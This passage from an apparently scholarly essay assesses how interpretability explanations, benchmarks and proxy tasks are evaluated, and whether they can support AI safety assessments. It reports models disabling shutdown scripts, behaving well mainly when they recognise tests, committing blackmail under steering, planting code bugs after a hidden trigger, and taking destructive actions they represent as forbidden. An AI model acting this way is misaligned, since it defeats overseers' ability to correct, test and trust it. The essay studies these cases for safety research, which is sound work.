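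A critic could object that nobody can apply the requirement about real entities while researchers disagree about which features are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that a network which handles new data must have learned regularities from its training data, so it has some internal structure for an explanation to match, whether or not anyone has found it. This reply is plausible, but we can't use it to determine which explanation matches that structure.

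Their second paper is about how to choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention a case in which two groups gave apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradicted each other. They propose comparing explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and they define many of these mathematically. For two observations *x*₁ and *x*₂, the co-explanation of an explanation *E* is

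log [ P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *E*) / ( P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*) ) ].

This measures how much better *E* predicts the observations together than it does separately. Let *x*₁ be a successful swap to California and *x*₂ a successful swap to Georgia. Suppose one explanation implies that a single mechanism handles all the states, so that both swaps work or both fail, with equal chances. Each success then has a probability of ½, and so does the pair. The ratio of the pair's probability to the product of the separate probabilities is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, which gives a score of 1 bit using base-2 logarithms. A rival explanation on which the model memorised each state separately might also give each success a probability of ½, but it would give the pair only ¼, so the ratio would be 1 and the score zero. Friedman and Kitcher would presumably approve of this measure.

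Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. Roughly, no small change to the explanation should improve its fit by more than it adds in complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that autoencoder explanations meet this standard. Some features have little effect on the network's output, so researchers can adjust them almost freely. Researchers also often enlarge their dictionaries of features without a clear reason. Circuits do badly on co-explanation because most researchers study one circuit at a time.

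They are more optimistic about autoencoders chosen by description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation, than about those chosen by the number of active elements. They report that using description length avoids unwanted splitting of features, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size, and makes the explanation unique. That would remove much of the discretion a Bell-like critic complains about. But description length depends on the background theory one assumes, and they accept that interpretability still lacks an agreed measure of simplicity.

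The virtues can also conflict, since a more accurate explanation is often more complicated. One response is to look for explanations that can't be made simpler without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing simplicity. This rules out some explanations but may still leave several to choose from.

The compact proof is the method they rate most highly. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy on a stated set of inputs. Running the network on every input always gives a guarantee, but this takes 1,000 runs for a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. If the network first adds *a* and *b*, the program might need to check only 190 cases (19 possible sums with each of the 10 values of *c*), plus whatever it takes to prove that the network treats all pairs with the same sum alike. A wrong explanation would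 not support this shortcut, so the guarantee would be weaker or the proof longer.

Compact proofs come closer than anything else here to passing the structural test. Their scope is explicit because the guarantee covers a specified set of inputs, and they do not depend on a settled definition of a feature. But when Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

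### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks make less ambitious comparisons but apply to ordinary language models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables such as the *S* in the addition example. The tasks are choosing the right name in a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark includes the last two partly because researchers had studied them less heavily than the first two.

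The circuit track defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. "Empty" means that the researcher has replaced the activations of every component. Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole network and 0 for the empty circuit. A circuit with *m* = 3 then has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with *m* = 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25, which can happen if it leaves out components that hold the right answer back.

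Someone who wants to know what helps the model succeed will prefer a circuit that scores 1.25 to one that scores 0.75, but the two are equally good for explaining how the model works, since each is 0.25 away from 1. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies often mixed up these aims, so they report a separate score for each. They calculate both scores over a range of circuit sizes, so that a method can't do well just because someone picked a convenient size.

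They also point out that the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces one of the names in a sentence with a random name, the researcher is testing whether the circuit ranks the right name above a random one, not above the other name in the sentence. The benchmark fixes the altered prompts in advance, so individual studies don't have to choose them, but the benchmark's designers still had to use their judgment.

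On the track for variables, distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods using non-linear functions improved substantially on this track.

The improvement is hard to interpret, because a higher score from a flexible map may reflect the map rather than the network. The benchmark partly guards against this, because its private test set for the task with names uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Non-linear maps for untrained models failed on this kind of change. Running the winning methods on untrained copies of the same models would be an easy additional check.

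### Judging methods by their usefulness

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks because the field's progress had been slow. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the ones it expects more powerful AI to pose.

The team says it spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but learned little about whether they would lead to an understanding of a network, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error implied. The team learned much more from trying to use autoencoders for something, as when it compared them with simple probes on jailbreaks.

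Its advice that researchers should not state their evidence purely in the vocabulary of interpretability is very close to the Healey-like test. For example, the claim that a feature is "causally meaningful" and that the texts that activate it seem to be about being tested is weak evidence. The finding that adding a vector made from prompts about tests makes the model more likely to commit blackmail is better evidence, because anyone can recognise blackmail without having a view about features.

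The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was good at recognising when researchers were testing it. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not work better.

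The example also shows that we still need to ask what a vector represents even when it is useful. If the vector also represented something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. The 8% figure is informative about the model's ordinary behaviour only if the vector's label is roughly correct.

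The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a field that pursues both understanding and task scores will end up pursuing only the scores. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources and have to compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever performed better, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Google DeepMind replies to this kind of worry that a proxy task can be about understanding. For example, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and another group tried to discover it. The reply shows that the pragmatic approach allows for understanding, but the essay's objection is about what researchers will do once a score decides which work counts.

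Tasks can also be poor substitutes for the real problem. A lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made of such cases and miss any model that lies without writing this. The team recommends looking for these gaps and testing on different data, so its approach also needs some account of reach.

### Repairing a fault and vouching for a system

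How much reach an explanation needs depends on its intended use. Another of the team's investigations was a fairly pure case of debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

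This explanation doesn't mention features, yet it passes most of the Healey-like test. It identifies what the behaviour depended on, and the researchers could confirm this by changing the prompt. It didn't need much reach because they were explaining a failure they had already observed. When the research group Palisade later tried the same instruction on other companies' models, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. That doesn't undermine the explanation of Gemini's behaviour, but anyone who had relied on it to conclude that Codex wouldn't resist would have been wrong.

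Assurance is harder because it concerns situations that nobody has examined. Testing alone can provide only limited assurance. If a model behaves well on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000, since (0.999)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Over a million uses, that still allows for nearly 1,000 failures, and the calculation assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in the test. An explanation would be most valuable where this assumption fails, but it can help only if there is reason to think that the explanation still applies there. The Dallas explanation did worst on this part of the Healey-like test.

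### Interpretability as evidence of safety

AI companies have begun to use interpretability in safety assessments anyway. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes attribution graphs and autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) goes further and uses an experiment on a model's internal representations in an argument about risk. The update concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, and judges the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

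This judgement could be wrong if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers therefore inhibited the internal vectors related to this recognition and repeated their automated behavioural tests. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse. Other behaviours, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, changed little.

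If the vectors carry the information the model uses to recognise tests, and inhibiting them removes that information, the result supports the claim that the model's low rates of deception and power-seeking *on those tests* did not depend much on recognising them. It doesn't show that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive. If the model could still recognise tests in some other way, we would expect those rates to change little even if it had such a tendency.

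How much a result like this should reassure us depends on how often the method would catch a model that was hiding something. Suppose, for illustration, that before the experiment there is a 10% chance that the model is hiding something, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 90% of such models, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If it catches 20%, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%.

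Anthropic is careful to call the experiment "some evidence" against misbehaviour that appears only when a situation seems real, and says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect such misbehaviour. It cites work by Hua and colleagues in support of the method in general, but adds that nobody has shown that this work applies to Anthropic's own settings. The researchers also did not use the method in their most realistic tests. To protect against the problem, the company relies mainly on monitoring real use of the model by its own staff, where there is no test for the model to recognise.

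The experiment does about as well as the Dallas explanation on the Bell-like test, since its vectors are exact but their label is imprecise. It does better on the Healey-like requirement for an independent description, because one can count, without mentioning vectors, how often a model cooperates with misuse. It lacks a rule for when the result applies to other situations.

One way to look for such a rule is to plant a fault and see whether an audit finds it. Anthropic has tested its wider auditing process this way four times. Audits found the misaligned models in the first three exercises. In the fourth, a team trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although the company's monitoring system caught it. An audit may therefore miss behaviour whose trigger rarely or never occurs in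 the situations it covers.

A more recent claim depends more heavily on what internal representations mean. Anthropic says in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". An engineer who just wants an alarm for such actions may need only a representation that is reliably active during them. The word "aware" implies more. By Harding's standard, for instance, the model would have to use the information that an action is forbidden, and be capable of misrepresenting a permitted action as forbidden. Researchers could test this by changing the representation and checking whether the model becomes more or less willing to act, or to hide what it has done.
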